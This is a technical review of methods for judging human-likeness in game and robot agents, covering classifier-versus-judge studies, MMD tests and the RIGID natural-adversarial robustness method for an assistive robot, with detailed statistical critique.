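The task is to run to a marked goal in a commercial third-person action game. The character starts on an island, jumps across to the main map, and heads for the goal, which appears at random in one of 16 places. The map measures about 500 by 320 metres. The researchers switched off attacks and special abilities so only navigation remained.

Seven players, from casual to advanced, recorded 140 runs. All knew the map well. Devlin and colleagues used 100 runs by four of the players to train and validate the classifiers, and kept the other three players' 40 runs for testing.

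The two agents learned by reinforcement learning, without human recordings. Their reward increased as they approached the goal, with a bonus for arriving, a penalty for dying and a small penalty for every step. Both chose from eight actions, including turns of 30, 45 or 90 degrees to either side. The symbolic agent received its own position, the direction and distance of the goal, and the average depth of the scene in front of it. The hybrid agent also received a depth image of 32 by 32 pixels. Devlin and colleagues expected the image to make the hybrid agent behave more like a human, since human players also steer by what they see.

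Players had to stop the recording by hand, so each human clip ended with the character standing still, an obvious clue that a human was playing. Devlin and colleagues cut the last one to three seconds from the human clips before showing them to judges. They do not clearly state whether they also trimmed the recordings used to train the classifiers. If they did not, a classifier could have learned to rely on the pause, which would have been missing from the trimmed test clips.

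### Six classifiers and sixty judges

The six classifiers differed mainly in their inputs. Two received only the character's coordinates on the map, either one position at a time or five in a row. Devlin and colleagues say the single-position version matches the usual discriminator in adversarial imitation learning. Two others received video frames, either one at a time or in sequences of 20. The fifth received a top-down drawing of the whole route. The last received a "bar code", made by averaging each video frame to a single line of colours and stacking the lines into one picture.

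All six classifiers learned only from labels marking each run as human or agent, using 100 human runs and 198 agent runs. Human judgements were used only in testing. Given two clips, a classifier chose the one it scored as more human.

Sixty people recruited from internal mailing lists acted as judges, 30 in each of two studies. Each judge watched ten pairs of clips and said which in each pair was more likely to be human. Six pairs compared a person with an agent, which was the hybrid agent in the first study and the symbolic agent in the second. The other four pairs compared the two agents.

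Judges picked the person 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% of the time against the symbolic one. When they compared the two agents, they preferred the hybrid agent 78% of the time in the first study and 62% in the second.

These results are hard to reconcile. If the hybrid agent looks more human, it should be harder to tell from a person, but judges were slightly more accurate with it and more certain of their answers. The difference in accuracy is only just significant (p = 0.046) and may be chance. Still, it is a reason to doubt that all clips can be ranked on a single scale of human-likeness.

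Devlin and colleagues noticed the drop from 78% to 62% and suggest that judgements may depend on context, since the judges in each study saw a different agent next to people. They think a confound is unlikely because they matched the characteristics of the clips. But their significance test (p = 0.013) allows for variation between judges, not between clips, and each study had only four agent pairs. The two studies probably showed different clips, since the test set of 40 videos is just large enough for 20 pairs without repeats. If so, one or two unusual clips could account for much of the drop.

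### Finding the person and ranking the agents

The table gives the results for each classifier, averaged over five training runs. The second column shows how often the classifier picked out the person in a human–agent pair. The last two columns compare the classifier with the judges on pairs of agents. A rank correlation of 1 means the classifier and the judges ordered the pairs identically, and −1 means their orders were opposite.

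| Classifier's input | Picks the person (12 pairs) | Agrees with most judges on two agents (8 pairs) | Rank correlation on two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 0.850 | 0.475 | −0.244 |
| Five positions | 0.850 | 0.400 | −0.249 |
| One video frame | 0.633 | 0.225 | −0.165 |
| Sequence of frames | 0.767 | 0.425 | −0.056 |
| Top-down drawing | 0.583 | 0.525 | −0.093 |
| Bar code | 0.717 | 0.475 | −0.095 |

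The best classifiers identified the person about as well as the average judge did. Devlin and colleagues describe this as high agreement with human judgement, but it is weaker evidence than that description suggests. The majority of judges was right on all 12 human–agent pairs, so agreeing with the majority meant identifying the true source. A classifier that always identified the source correctly would have scored 100% on both accuracy and agreement with the majority, even if it captured nothing about human perception.

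A better test is whether a classifier was more confident on the pairs where more judges agreed. The highest rank correlation was 0.36, for the classifier that received single positions, and two of the six correlations were slightly negative. With 12 pairs, random orderings produce correlations with a standard deviation of 0.30, so even 0.36 could easily be due to chance.

The samples are small throughout. An accuracy of 0.850 means 10.2 correct pairs out of 12, on average, and a classifier that gets 10 out of 12 right has a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 95%. Choosing between two clips is also easier than labelling one. Sampling error aside, 85% accuracy on pairs implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.45 between human and agent runs, while the same accuracy on single clips would imply at least 0.7.

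No classifier did noticeably better than chance at comparing pairs of agents. Always choosing the hybrid agent would probably have matched the judges more often. All six average correlations are negative, but correlations between random orderings of eight pairs have a standard deviation of 0.38, so there is no good evidence that the classifiers ranked the agents backwards. The judges were also far from unanimous, which limits how well any classifier could have done.

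### Why the second task is harder for a source classifier

A source classifier is trained to separate human clips from synthetic ones, not to rank one agent above another. Clips from all agents carry the label "synthetic", and the loss falls as their scores fall. Once every agent clip scores close to zero, ordering those clips correctly reduces the loss very little.

Even an ideal classifier would not solve this, because its score also depends on how often the agents show each behaviour. Suppose that people hug a wall in 2% of runs and spin on the spot in 1%, while the agents hug a wall in 40% and spin in 5%. Wall-hugging scores 0.02/0.42, or about 0.05, and spinning scores 0.01/0.06, or about 0.17. The classifier ranks spinning as more human, although people do it half as often and it would probably look stranger to a judge. If the hybrid agent does most of the wall-hugging and the symbolic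 agent does most of the spinning, the classifier will rank the agents in the wrong order while identifying both as synthetic.

Another problem is that the classifier and the judges had different inputs. A classifier that receives one position at a time has no information about speed, turning or the camera, so it can learn only which parts of the map people and agents pass through. That was enough for 85% accuracy, and adding the next four positions did not improve it. The judges saw a character running with a camera following it, rather than coordinates, so they probably reached the same answers from different evidence. Both kinds of evidence point to the true source on human–agent pairs, but when both clips come from agents, there is no correct answer for the classifier and the judges to agree on.

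Devlin and colleagues had predicted that classifiers would match people better if they received what people see. They think the video classifiers did worse because they over-fitted. The coordinate classifiers were less accurate than the others on the validation data, which came from the same four players and agent versions as the training data, but they did better on new players and new versions. The top-down drawing contains much of the same information as the coordinates but gave the lowest accuracy, 0.583. One likely reason is that each run supplies hundreds of positions but only one drawing. The result does not show that coordinates are a better guide to human-likeness than video, because the video classifiers might well have done better with thousands of recordings.

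### Comparing distributions without a classifier

In *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, Colbert and Saeedi (2022) replaced the classifier with a statistical test. They cut each run into snippets of 4 to 32 time steps and shifted every snippet to start at the same point. This removed the character's position on the map, which was the only input to Devlin and colleagues' single-position classifier.

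They compare the snippets using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are human snippets, y and y′ are the agent's, E is an average, and k measures similarity, with its highest value for identical snippets and lower values the more they differ. The first two terms measure how similar snippets are within each group, and the third measures similarity between the groups. With a suitable choice of k, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

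A permutation test would be the usual way to judge whether the distance is larger than chance. It shuffles the source labels many times and counts how often the shuffled groups are as far apart as the real ones. Colbert and Saeedi took their idea from a test of this kind, but found its p-values of little use for ranking because they were almost always 0. Their own test draws small random subsamples with replacement:

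1. Draw m human and m agent snippets, compute the MMD, and repeat 1,000 times.
2. Find the value that a fraction α of these distances fall below, with α set to 0.1, for example.
3. Pool all the snippets and repeat the first step, drawing both subsamples from the pool.
4. Report the share of pooled distances that exceed the value from step 2.

If people and the agent move identically, the result is close to 1 − α, or 90% in this example. A lower result means their movement differs more.

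Colbert and Saeedi applied the test to Devlin and colleagues' recordings. With α = 0.1 and snippets of four steps, two random halves of the human data scored 90.5% against each other. Against the human data, the hybrid agent scored 19.6% and the symbolic agent 8.6%. The hybrid agent scored higher at every setting they tried, which matches the judges' ranking. This is encouraging, but with only two agents, a random ranking would match the judges' half the time. The percentages also depend on the subsample size m. A larger m makes the same difference easier to detect, so results from experiments with different values of m are not comparable.

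A second experiment suggests that comparing short snippets misses a lot. Two people, a reinforcement learning agent and a scripted agent collected tokens in a maze. With four-step snippets, the two people scored 70.1% against each other and the learning agent scored 74.2% against both people combined, so the agent was rated closer to the people than they were to each other. With 16-step snippets, the order reversed, at 79.4% for the people and 74.7% for the agent. The agent fell off the map six times as often as the person who fell more, but falls are rare and take up few snippets, so they barely affect the result. No judges watched these runs, so Colbert and Saeedi could compare the ranking only with their own impressions.

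The scripted agent scored 0% in every setting, so the test catches large differences. But Devlin and colleagues' game runs at about 60 ticks per second. If a time step is one tick, the longest snippets cover about half a second, too short to contain a detour or a change of mind.

### An agent that judges could not pick out

Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, built a more convincing agent for the same task without using a discriminator. They watched recordings of the two earlier agents and noted three faults: wild camera swings, frequent collisions with walls, and unexpectedly slow stretches. They added a penalty for each fault to the hybrid agent's reward. They also increased the number of turning angles on each side from three to six so that the agent could move more smoothly.

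In three studies, 192 crowd workers each watched six pairs of clips, with a person in one clip and an agent in the other. The median judge picked the person 83% of the time against either the symbolic or the hybrid agent, and 50% of the time against the new one. Only the new agent passed by Milani and colleagues' criterion, which requires the 95% confidence interval for the median to include 50%.

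This criterion is lenient because, with only six pairs, the median judge's score can move only in coarse steps. If every judge had a 57% chance of being right on each pair, the median would still be three out of six, however many judges took part. All 92 judges of the new agent also saw the same six pairs, so the study is stronger evidence about those clips than about the agent's behaviour in general. Even so, hand-written penalties produced the large fall from 83% to 50%.

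Milani and colleagues also asked the judges for their reasons and sorted 395 of the answers into categories. Smoothness was the most common, making up about 40% of the labels for behaviour that judges thought human and 49% of those for behaviour they thought artificial. Judges also mentioned how purposeful the character seemed and whether it responded to its surroundings. A single position on the map shows none of these qualities, which suggests that the coordinate classifiers of 2021 relied on different evidence than the judges did.

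The judges looked at the same things but sometimes interpreted them differently. The most accurate judges tended to describe smooth movement as human, while the less accurate ones more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an artificial agent to move perfectly.

Judges also interpreted the question in different ways. It asked which character moved more like a human "would in the real world". One judge objected to a long jump because a real person would have been badly hurt. Another thought that bumping into a wall looked human because distracted players do that. In a sample of 53 answers, 11 clearly referred to how people play games, two referred to how people move in real life, and 40 could not be classified. A critic trained on such judgements would learn a mixture of two standards. The 2021 question was worded differently, asking which video was "more likely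 to be human".

Milani and colleagues suggest an automated test to assess the traits that judges mentioned, but they report no classifier results for their agent. The agent would be a useful case for a new discriminator because it still turns by one of a fixed set of angles. A classifier given changes of direction might detect that easily, even though the judges did not.

### Later comparisons with judges

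Two later studies compare automatic measures with judges on different tasks, in which a simulated hand opens a door, hammers a nail, turns a pen or moves a ball. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) restrict the policy's actions instead of rewarding it for looking human. Their method, macro action quantization (MAQ), compresses short stretches of human demonstrations into a small set of action sequences, and the policy can choose only from that set. They tested MAQ with three reinforcement learning algorithms, IQL, SAC and RLPD.

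One of their automatic measures stretches or compresses an agent's run in time to align it with a human run, then computes the remaining distance between the two. They rescale this distance so that a random agent scores 0 and a person scores 1. Separately, 19 judges compared clips of agents with clips of people. In the table below, behavioural cloning means copying the demonstrated actions directly.

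| Agent | Similarity to human runs | Judges took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| MAQ with IQL | 0.63 | 32% |
| MAQ with SAC | 0.56 | 34% |
| MAQ with RLPD | 0.56 | 39% |
| IQL | 0.21 | 13% |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.16 | 24% |
| RLPD | 0.10 | 24% |
| SAC | −0.49 | 19% |

The three MAQ agents rank as more human than the other four on both the similarity measure and the judges' verdicts, but the two rankings differ within each group. MAQ with IQL has the highest similarity overall but fooled judges least often among the MAQ agents, and plain IQL has the highest similarity in its group but fooled judges least often there too. Each percentage rests on about 76 judgements and has a standard error of roughly five points, so some of this disagreement is noise. Still, the pattern resembles that of 2021, in that the automatic measure detects the large difference but is unreliable on the small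 ones.

Similarity scores and human judgments also disagree in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* by Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), which refines MAQ by adding a second, finer set of action sequences. The new method had its highest similarity with IQL (0.67, against 0.62 with RLPD), but the 22 judges mistook the RLPD version for a person more often (43% of trials, against 38% for the IQL version). For each agent and task, Luqman and colleagues drew the clips from the five best of 25 runs, ranked by success and human-likeness, so the 43% reflects the agent's best runs rather than its typical ones.

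Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, trained a classifier to distinguish people from bots in a turn-based tactical game. They used 93,195 game logs, far more data than Devlin and colleagues had. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.92 when averaged over the two classes. Bots raise this average because they are so common in the data that they are easy to classify correctly. For people alone, the reported precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.81 give an F1 score of about 0.84.

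The classifier depends mostly on statistics such as damage, grenades used and friendly fire. It scored 0.88 with those statistics alone and 0.59 with only maps of the units' positions. Friendly fire may well help distinguish bots from people. In one match, the bot shot through its own soldier to win, which people rarely do. But all the bots used the same basic method, so the classifier may have learned patterns specific to that method more than anything general about people. Świechowski and Ślęzak did not compare its scores with human judgments.

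### Using the classifier as a reward

Devlin and colleagues did not use their classifiers to reward an agent, and they recommend against it because agents can exploit a static classifier, here called a frozen discriminator. They cite earlier work for this risk and do not test it. An agent rewarded by the single-position classifier, one of their most accurate, could score highly without learning to move like a person, by standing still at any spot that people often cross and the training agents rarely did.

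A classifier that can't rank agents is also a poor training reward, even if the policy never exploits it. A policy improves in many small steps, and at each one the reward has to distinguish a slightly better version from a slightly worse one. Comparing two agents is much closer to that task than telling a human from an agent, and all six classifiers failed at that comparison.

Świechowski and Ślęzak are more optimistic. They suggest improving bots until the classifier mistakes them for people, then retraining the classifier and repeating the process. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) has since used a similar reward for text, training language models to be indistinguishable from human users. Retraining the game classifier would amount to slow co-training, which Świechowski and Ślęzak have not reported trying. Developers who tried it would still need human judges or a fresh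 discriminator at the end.

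## Simulated people who make an assistive robot fail

In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, Jerry Zhi-Yang He, Zackory Erickson, Daniel Brown and Anca Dragan present RIGID, a method for testing robots that help people with everyday tasks. RIGID trains simulated people to make a robot fail, while a discriminator penalises them for moving unnaturally. The method produces a set of failures and a curve showing how much harm people can cause at each level of naturalness.

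### Why an unrestricted adversary misleads

A robot trained with one simulated partner can work perfectly with that partner and fail with someone who moves slightly differently. Ordinary test runs may never reveal this. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that a limited number of runs will rarely cover all the edge cases that might make a policy fail, so a high average reward is weak evidence of robustness.

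The alternative is to search for failures on purpose. A second policy controls the simulated person and gets more reward when the robot gets less. The RIGID project page shows what happens when nothing else limits this adversary. The robot is supposed to scratch an itch on the person's arm, and the adversary learns to hide the arm. The robot fails, but any other robot would too, and few people who want a scratch would hide their arm.

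The same page shows a more worrying failure, because it could happen with any user: a small jerk of the arm sends the robot flailing and spinning. The size of a change to a simulated person's actions is a bad guide to whether a real person would move that way. People make some large movements all the time, and some small changes produce movements that nobody would make. Tests of image classifiers often limit an adversary to small changes, whereas RIGID limits how far the adversary's behaviour may depart from a set of reference trajectories.

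### The task and the reference data

The task comes from *Assistive Gym*, a physics simulator by Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019). A person sits in a chair that has a robot arm attached and has an itch at one of two points, on the forearm or the upper arm. Only the person knows where the itch is. The person and the robot share a reward that rises when the robot scratches the itch and falls when it touches other parts of the body or stays far away. An episode lasts 100 time steps, about 15 seconds, and counts as a success if the robot keeps up meaningful contact for 25 of them.

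The researchers first trained a simulated person and a robot together to maximise the shared reward, a procedure called co-optimisation. They then froze the person's policy and trained a new robot to assist that person. The new robot succeeded almost every time. The reference data consisted of forty trajectories of this pair, ten minutes in total, and included no recordings of people.

The researchers call the new robot's training "vanilla RL", meaning ordinary reinforcement learning, but the robot also learned by imitating the robot from the co-optimised pair. The imitation loss had a weight of 1 and the reinforcement learning loss a weight of 0.1. The new robot's weaknesses may therefore come as much from imitation as from reinforcement learning.

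### The objective and the training loop

The adversary's policy maximises

−R − λ × (divergence from the reference behaviour),

where R is the reward that the robot and the person share. At λ = 0 the adversary cares only about harm. At very large values of λ it should copy the reference person. The formula comes from a constrained problem, which is to minimise R while keeping the divergence below a limit δ. Nobody knows the right δ for human movement, so the researchers try many values of λ instead.

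The discriminator supplies the divergence. As in generative adversarial imitation learning, it trains alongside the policy:

1. The adversary interacts with the robot, whose policy stays fixed.
2. The adversary's policy takes one optimisation step on the objective above.
3. The discriminator takes one gradient step on the adversary's motion and the reference trajectories, and the loop repeats.

The discriminator D uses the least-squares loss with its labels swapped. Reference motion is labeled −1 and the adversary's motion +1, so low scores indicate natural motion. If p is the density of reference motion and q is the density of the adversary's motion, the ideal score is (q − p)/(q + p). The adversary's penalty is λ times the average of D² over its own motion.

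The printed loss differs from this because its reference term contains an exponential, and the placement of the brackets allows two readings, exp((D + 1)²) and (exp(D + 1))². The standard form, which *RoboStriker* (2026) gives for a boxing humanoid with the labels reversed, has only a squared difference. If the program really used the exponential, a perfect imitator would score about −0.26 under the first reading and −0.73 under the second, instead of 0. The exponential is probably a misprint, because the appendix derives the optimal discriminator without it. The appendix also swaps the two labels partway through.

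### Penalty and plotted naturalness

After training, the researchers plot each adversary by its naturalness and the harm it causes. They define naturalness as the share of the discriminator's scores below 0, whereas the training penalty used the squared score. These two measures can give very different results, as shown by four hypothetical policies whose scores each stay constant over time.

| Score at every step | Penalty (D²) | Plotted naturalness |
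|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| −0.05 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |

The penalty is smallest at 0 and rises in both directions, so the adversary is penalised as much for motion that the discriminator confidently takes for the reference person's as for motion that it confidently rejects. The plot shows only whether a score is above or below 0. A policy that has minimised its penalty scores at that threshold, where tiny errors in the discriminator determine whether it counts as natural. An appendix defines the plotted value differently, as the discriminator's mean prediction. The two definitions agree only if "prediction" means a yes-or-no label.

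A detail of the training changes both measures. To keep the discriminator stable, the researchers gave the reference data four times the weight of the adversary's motion. Minimising 4p(D + 1)² + q(D − 1)² gives an ideal score of

D = (q − 4p) / (q + 4p).

The score now crosses 0 where the adversary shows a motion four times as often as the reference person does. This makes the plot clearer, because a perfect imitator scores −0.6 everywhere and clearly counts as natural. But it distorts the penalty, because the same imitator incurs a penalty of 0.36λ. An adversary that showed only a quarter of the reference behaviour, with each motion four times as frequent as in the reference person, would score 0 and incur none. If the program applied the penalty and the weights as described, it rewarded mode collapse even with an ideal discriminator.

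### The search over λ and the frontier

Small changes in λ can switch the adversary from one kind of behaviour to another, so naturalness jumps instead of rising smoothly. RIGID starts with values of λ evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 10. It then adds new values between the pair across which naturalness changes most. The researchers ran three rounds of six values for each of three random seeds, for a total of 54 training runs per curve. Each run lasts about 576,000 time steps, or a full day of simulated interaction.

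For the vertical axis, they take the negative of the robot's reward and rescale it so that 200 becomes 0 and 1,400 becomes 1. They chose this range by trying motions by hand in virtual reality. The outermost points form the natural-adversarial frontier, the policies that no other policy beats on both naturalness and harm. For a robust robot, harm should drop sharply as soon as the person moves at all naturally. The vanilla robot instead had many failures at naturalness between 0.4 and 0.8.

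The area under the frontier summarizes the curve in one number, and a smaller area should mean a more robust robot. But the area can be misleading because it counts unnatural failures as heavily as natural ones. Suppose one robot causes a harm of 1 whenever naturalness is below 0.6 and none above that, while another causes a harm of 0.5 at every level. The second robot has the smaller area, 0.5 against 0.6, but only it harms people who move normally. He, Erickson, Brown and Dragan advise looking at the whole plot as well.

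The vertical axis has a similar problem, because a robot loses reward whether it stays too far from the itch or hits the person in the head. A high value may therefore mean that the robot fails to help, is dangerous, or both.

### Four robots compared

The researchers computed the area for four ways of training the robot. The vanilla robot learned with one simulated person, and the population-trained robot learned with three, following a method by Czempin and Gleave. PALM, from *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), learns a compact description of the partner from a varied population of simulated people. The fourth robot was the vanilla one trained further on failures that RIGID had found.

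| Robot | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| Population-trained | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned on RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 1.0 |

Alongside these figures, the researchers write that the existing robustness methods improve on vanilla training when measured by area. That holds for the population-trained robot but not for PALM, whose area is larger than vanilla training's. The researchers also describe PALM as trading performance for robustness, but by these figures it did worse on both.

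It is unclear whether PALM is less robust. The table has no measure of spread, and the researchers acknowledge that the search is partly random. Two vanilla robots that differed only in their random seed had visibly different frontiers. A gap of 0.038 could easily come from such variation. PALM also trained with itches anywhere on both arms, while the vanilla robot's itches were at two fixed points.

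The fine-tuned robot has the best area by a wide margin, with no loss of success. To train it, the researchers hand-picked the most harmful adversaries with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8 and used them as the robot's partner 15% of the time. The improvement shows that a robot can learn to cope with the failures RIGID finds. It is weaker evidence of general robustness, because the same method supplied both the extra training and the test. If some of those failures came from movements that no person makes, the area would shrink without any benefit to real users.

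### Three candidate motions

To see how such movements could get onto the frontier, suppose the adversary can choose among three motions. A badly harms the robot's performance, and the discriminator scores it as odd. B does less harm and scores as fairly natural. C does as much harm as A and is just as odd, but the discriminator wrongly gives it the same score as B. The last two columns show harm minus λ times the squared score.

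| Motion | Harm | Discriminator score | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Without C, the method works as intended. Once λ exceeds 0.3/0.77, or about 0.39, B scores higher than A, and the search moves from an implausible failure to a plausible one. When C is available, it is the best choice at every positive λ. It always beats B by 0.3 because both receive the same penalty.

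If λ were raised further, a harmless motion with a score of 0 would displace B once λ passed 15, but it would displace C only above 22.5. A tester who responded to odd-looking failures by raising λ to demand more naturalness would therefore lose B, the genuine failure, first.

The way the researchers assemble the frontier also favors misjudged motions. They keep only the outermost of 54 points, and a point with high harm and an undeservedly high naturalness score tends to be among those. If each run had an independent 5% chance of ending on a motion like C, the chance of at least one in the set would be 94%.

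Co-training offers some protection, since the discriminator should learn to reject C if the adversary keeps performing it. But the discriminator may lag behind the policy, and it cannot learn to detect flaws that don't show up in its inputs. A fresh discriminator, trained on each finished adversary, would catch errors missed because of the lag, and people watching the motion could catch both kinds. The researchers do not report using a fresh discriminator, so their evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the discriminator comes from their user studies.

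### What the user studies tested

In the first study, eight novices put on a virtual-reality headset and let the robot scratch them. One researcher then played the adversary by trying to make the robot collide with him or her. The study covered two versions of the vanilla robot. All the resulting points fell below RIGID's frontier, which the researchers take as evidence that the frontier encloses the failures people can produce.

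This result shows that the frontier was high enough, but not that its points are realistic, because the test does not detect exploitation. Motions like C would inflate the frontier, which would then enclose the human data by a wider margin, so the test gets easier to pass as the discriminator gets worse.

The study is a lenient test even of whether the frontier misses anything. The novices first watched three reference interactions, and the researchers told them to perform similar trajectories in their own way. People following that instruction are unlikely to do anything unexpected. There were also only eight novices. If 30% of users would produce a point above the frontier, a group of eight would include none of them about 6% of the time.

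The expert had more freedom but was a single person, who already knew the system. Another experiment suggests that people are poor at this kind of search. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), volunteers used joysticks to push a simulated four-legged robot and alter its steering commands, and the researchers concluded that it is hard to find a controller's weaknesses through human experience. We should therefore expect RIGID's 54 days of simulated interaction to outperform one person. The expert said the first robot was easier to break, simply by extending an arm. That robot also had the larger area, but two robots are too few to make this agreement strong evidence.

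The second study tests exploitation more directly. Fifteen novices compared motions from RIGID with the earlier users' motions that had similar naturalness scores, and chose which was closer to the reference. If the frontier were full of motions like C, the novices should have chosen the users' motions more often. The researchers report no large difference.

That is the right comparison, but the raters saw only still images of single time steps, which can show an impossible pose but not a jerk or a strange rhythm. Raters who could not tell and guessed would also split about evenly. If each rater counts as one vote, a near-even split among 15 people is compatible with anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters of the population finding the users' motion closer.

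Two supplementary studies each had five raters judge 30 pairs of trajectories. In one, the pairs had similar naturalness but differed in harm by more than 0.3. Raters scored from 0 to 7 how well the robot achieved its goal and how much danger it caused, and the researchers subtracted the goal score from the danger score. Motions higher on the plot were more dangerous by this measure. But the subtraction has the same ambiguity as the reward. A robot that never reaches the person would score 0 on both scales, and a robot that scratches perfectly and safely would end up with −7, so the harmless failure would be rated seven points more dangerous.

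In the other study, the pairs had similar harm but differed in naturalness by more than 0.3, and raters judged how closely each trajectory resembled the reference. They gave higher ratings to the trajectories that the discriminator scored as more natural. This is the best evidence that the discriminator measures something people can also see. However, the study tested only large differences, and the game classifiers in the previous section did much better on large differences than on small ones. A few misjudged motions would barely change the average over 30 pairs, but they could determine the height of the frontier.

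### A discriminator without memory

RIGID's discriminator scores one time step at a time. He, Erickson, Brown and Dragan list this as a limitation and say that the failures they found mostly depend on particular states rather than on how the motion unfolds over time. They expect that a discriminator with memory would help find subtler timing failures but make policy learning harder.

A discriminator that judges longer stretches of motion is more likely to remove points from the frontier than to add them, because in principle it can only tighten the limit on the adversary. If subtle timing failures exist, the present discriminator already permits them, and the adversary has either not found them or found easier ones.

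In *PhysHSI* (2025), a humanoid picks up and carries objects, and the discriminator judges clips of several frames. RIGID has only 40 reference trajectories, which might be too little data for a discriminator that judges clips.

The choice of features causes a different problem. In their advice on applying RIGID to new tasks, the researchers explain that naturalness in the itch-scratching task depends on the robot's poses, velocities and contact forces. Those features describe the robot's behaviour, which the person influences but does not control. If someone twitches in an ordinary way and the robot starts to spin, the discriminator would score the episode as unnatural, because the reference data contains no spinning robots. The naturalness axis would then partly measure harm, and the worst failures would get lower naturalness scores because of their severity. This error is the opposite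 of the one with motion C, since it hides failures that real people could cause.

### Natural compared with a simulated person

The reference trajectories come from a policy trained to earn reward in a simulator, so a high naturalness score means that a motion resembles this policy's. The raters in the user studies also judged resemblance to the policy's motion, and none were asked whether a person would move that way. He, Erickson, Brown and Dragan acknowledge this and recommend using real interaction data.

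Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* that training a simulated person and a robot on the same reward leaves out preferences the robot cannot observe, such as how much force a real person will accept. A co-optimised person also learns to move in whatever way makes that robot succeed. Someone with a tremor, a stiff shoulder or a dislike of being touched would depart from the reference motion without doing anything unnatural.

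Direct evidence also shows that simulated people can be a poor guide to real ones. Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020), in *Assistive VR Gym*, trained robots entirely in simulation on four tasks, including itch scratching, then tested them with eight real participants in virtual reality. The robots performed poorly. The researchers then revised the training, partly by improving the biomechanical models of the simulated people. The revised robots did significantly better, and the improved simulated people matched the participants more closely.

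RIGID's frontier is still good evidence of one kind of fragility. The vanilla robot trained with the same simulated person who supplied the reference data, so the naturalness axis shows roughly how far the adversary has moved from the robot's training partner. A robot that fails when its partner's movement changes slightly from what it trained with is fragile, whether or not a real person would move that way. The frontier is much weaker evidence about how often, or with whom, the robot would fail in someone's home.

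### Scores from different discriminators

Each value of λ has its own adversary and its own discriminator, yet the frontier shows all the scores on one axis. As in the room-crossing example, discriminators trained against different opponents can give the same movement different scores.

Scoring each adversary with its own discriminator can still make sense, because an ideal discriminator would correctly measure how far its adversary is from the reference. In practice, the discriminators differ in how well they have learned, and a weak one makes its adversary look natural. The researchers show that three discriminators from different values of λ differ in how accurately they recognise the adversaries' motion. All three classify the reference trajectories correctly, but they were trained on those trajectories. A fairer comparison would train a fresh discriminator for each adversary, with the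 same amount of data and number of updates, and test it on held-out trajectories.

The eight novices and the expert had no discriminator of their own, so one or more of the adversaries' discriminators must have scored them, and the researchers do not say which. The choice could move the users' points far to the left or right, which could change whether they fall under the frontier and which pairs counted as equally natural in the study with 15 raters.

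Training a new discriminator on the users' motion would not fix the comparison. It would probably learn very easily to separate the motion of eight people with hand controllers from that of a simulated policy, and by that standard the real people would count as less natural than the policy.

A measure that involves no adversary avoids part of the problem. In an appendix, the researchers replaced the discriminator with the maximum mean discrepancy, the same distance between sets of samples that Colbert and Saeedi used for game characters. The search then found some failures that the discriminator version had missed, but did worse in other cases. The researchers plotted the new adversaries on the old discriminator-based axis. Plotting the original adversaries on the new axis would have been a better check for exploitation of the discriminator, because a motion that fools a discriminator would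 not necessarily be close to the reference by a different measure.

### Other ways to keep an adversary plausible

No one seems to have published a replication or detailed critique of RIGID. Most related work uses other methods for the same goal.

One approach is to let the adversary choose only among behaviours that a generative model can produce. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) do this for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*. They first train a model on the play of simulated partners and freeze it. The adversary then searches the model's inputs for ones that produce partners with whom the learning agent does badly. Because the frozen model cannot learn new behaviours, the researchers expect every partner it produces to be cooperative.

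Their objective also deals with the hidden arm. The adversary maximises regret, which is the score a partner gets when playing with a copy of itself minus the score it gets with the learning agent. A partner who sabotages every game also does badly with its own copy, so sabotage produces no regret. When the researchers used the agent's low score as the objective, the adversary settled on partners such as one who stood still in a corner. A similar test for an assistive robot could measure harm against what the best possible robot would achieve with the same person. Hiding an arm would then cause no regret, while a small jerk that sends the robot spinning would cause a lot.

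Chaudhary and colleagues tested their agent with 40 people. It scored 38% higher than the previous best method in the harder of two kitchens and showed no significant difference in the other. So training against a constrained adversary can help with real partners, but nobody has yet tested whether it does for the robot fine-tuned on RIGID's failures. The frozen model also carries risks, because it learned from simulated players and nothing in the published objective keeps the adversary close to the model's training inputs. Far from those inputs, the model's output is an extrapolation, as a frozen discriminator's score is.

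*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) reviews a method that looks for many different failures instead of the single worst one. The program divides the possible scenarios into cells, for example by how rational the simulated person is and how far apart two objects are, and keeps the worst failure it finds in each cell. An inattentive user who forgets to empty a pot of boiling water then has her own cell and does not compete with more extreme cases. A misjudged motion like C could still be kept in its own cell, but it could not replace B in a different one.

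In this line of work, generative models trained on human-made examples create realistic environments. These environments often break basic requirements, such as the robot being able to reach the pot, so a separate program makes the smallest edit that satisfies a list of explicit rules. Similar rules could supplement RIGID's discriminator. For example, limits on joint angles and sudden acceleration would rule out some impossible motions regardless of their score.

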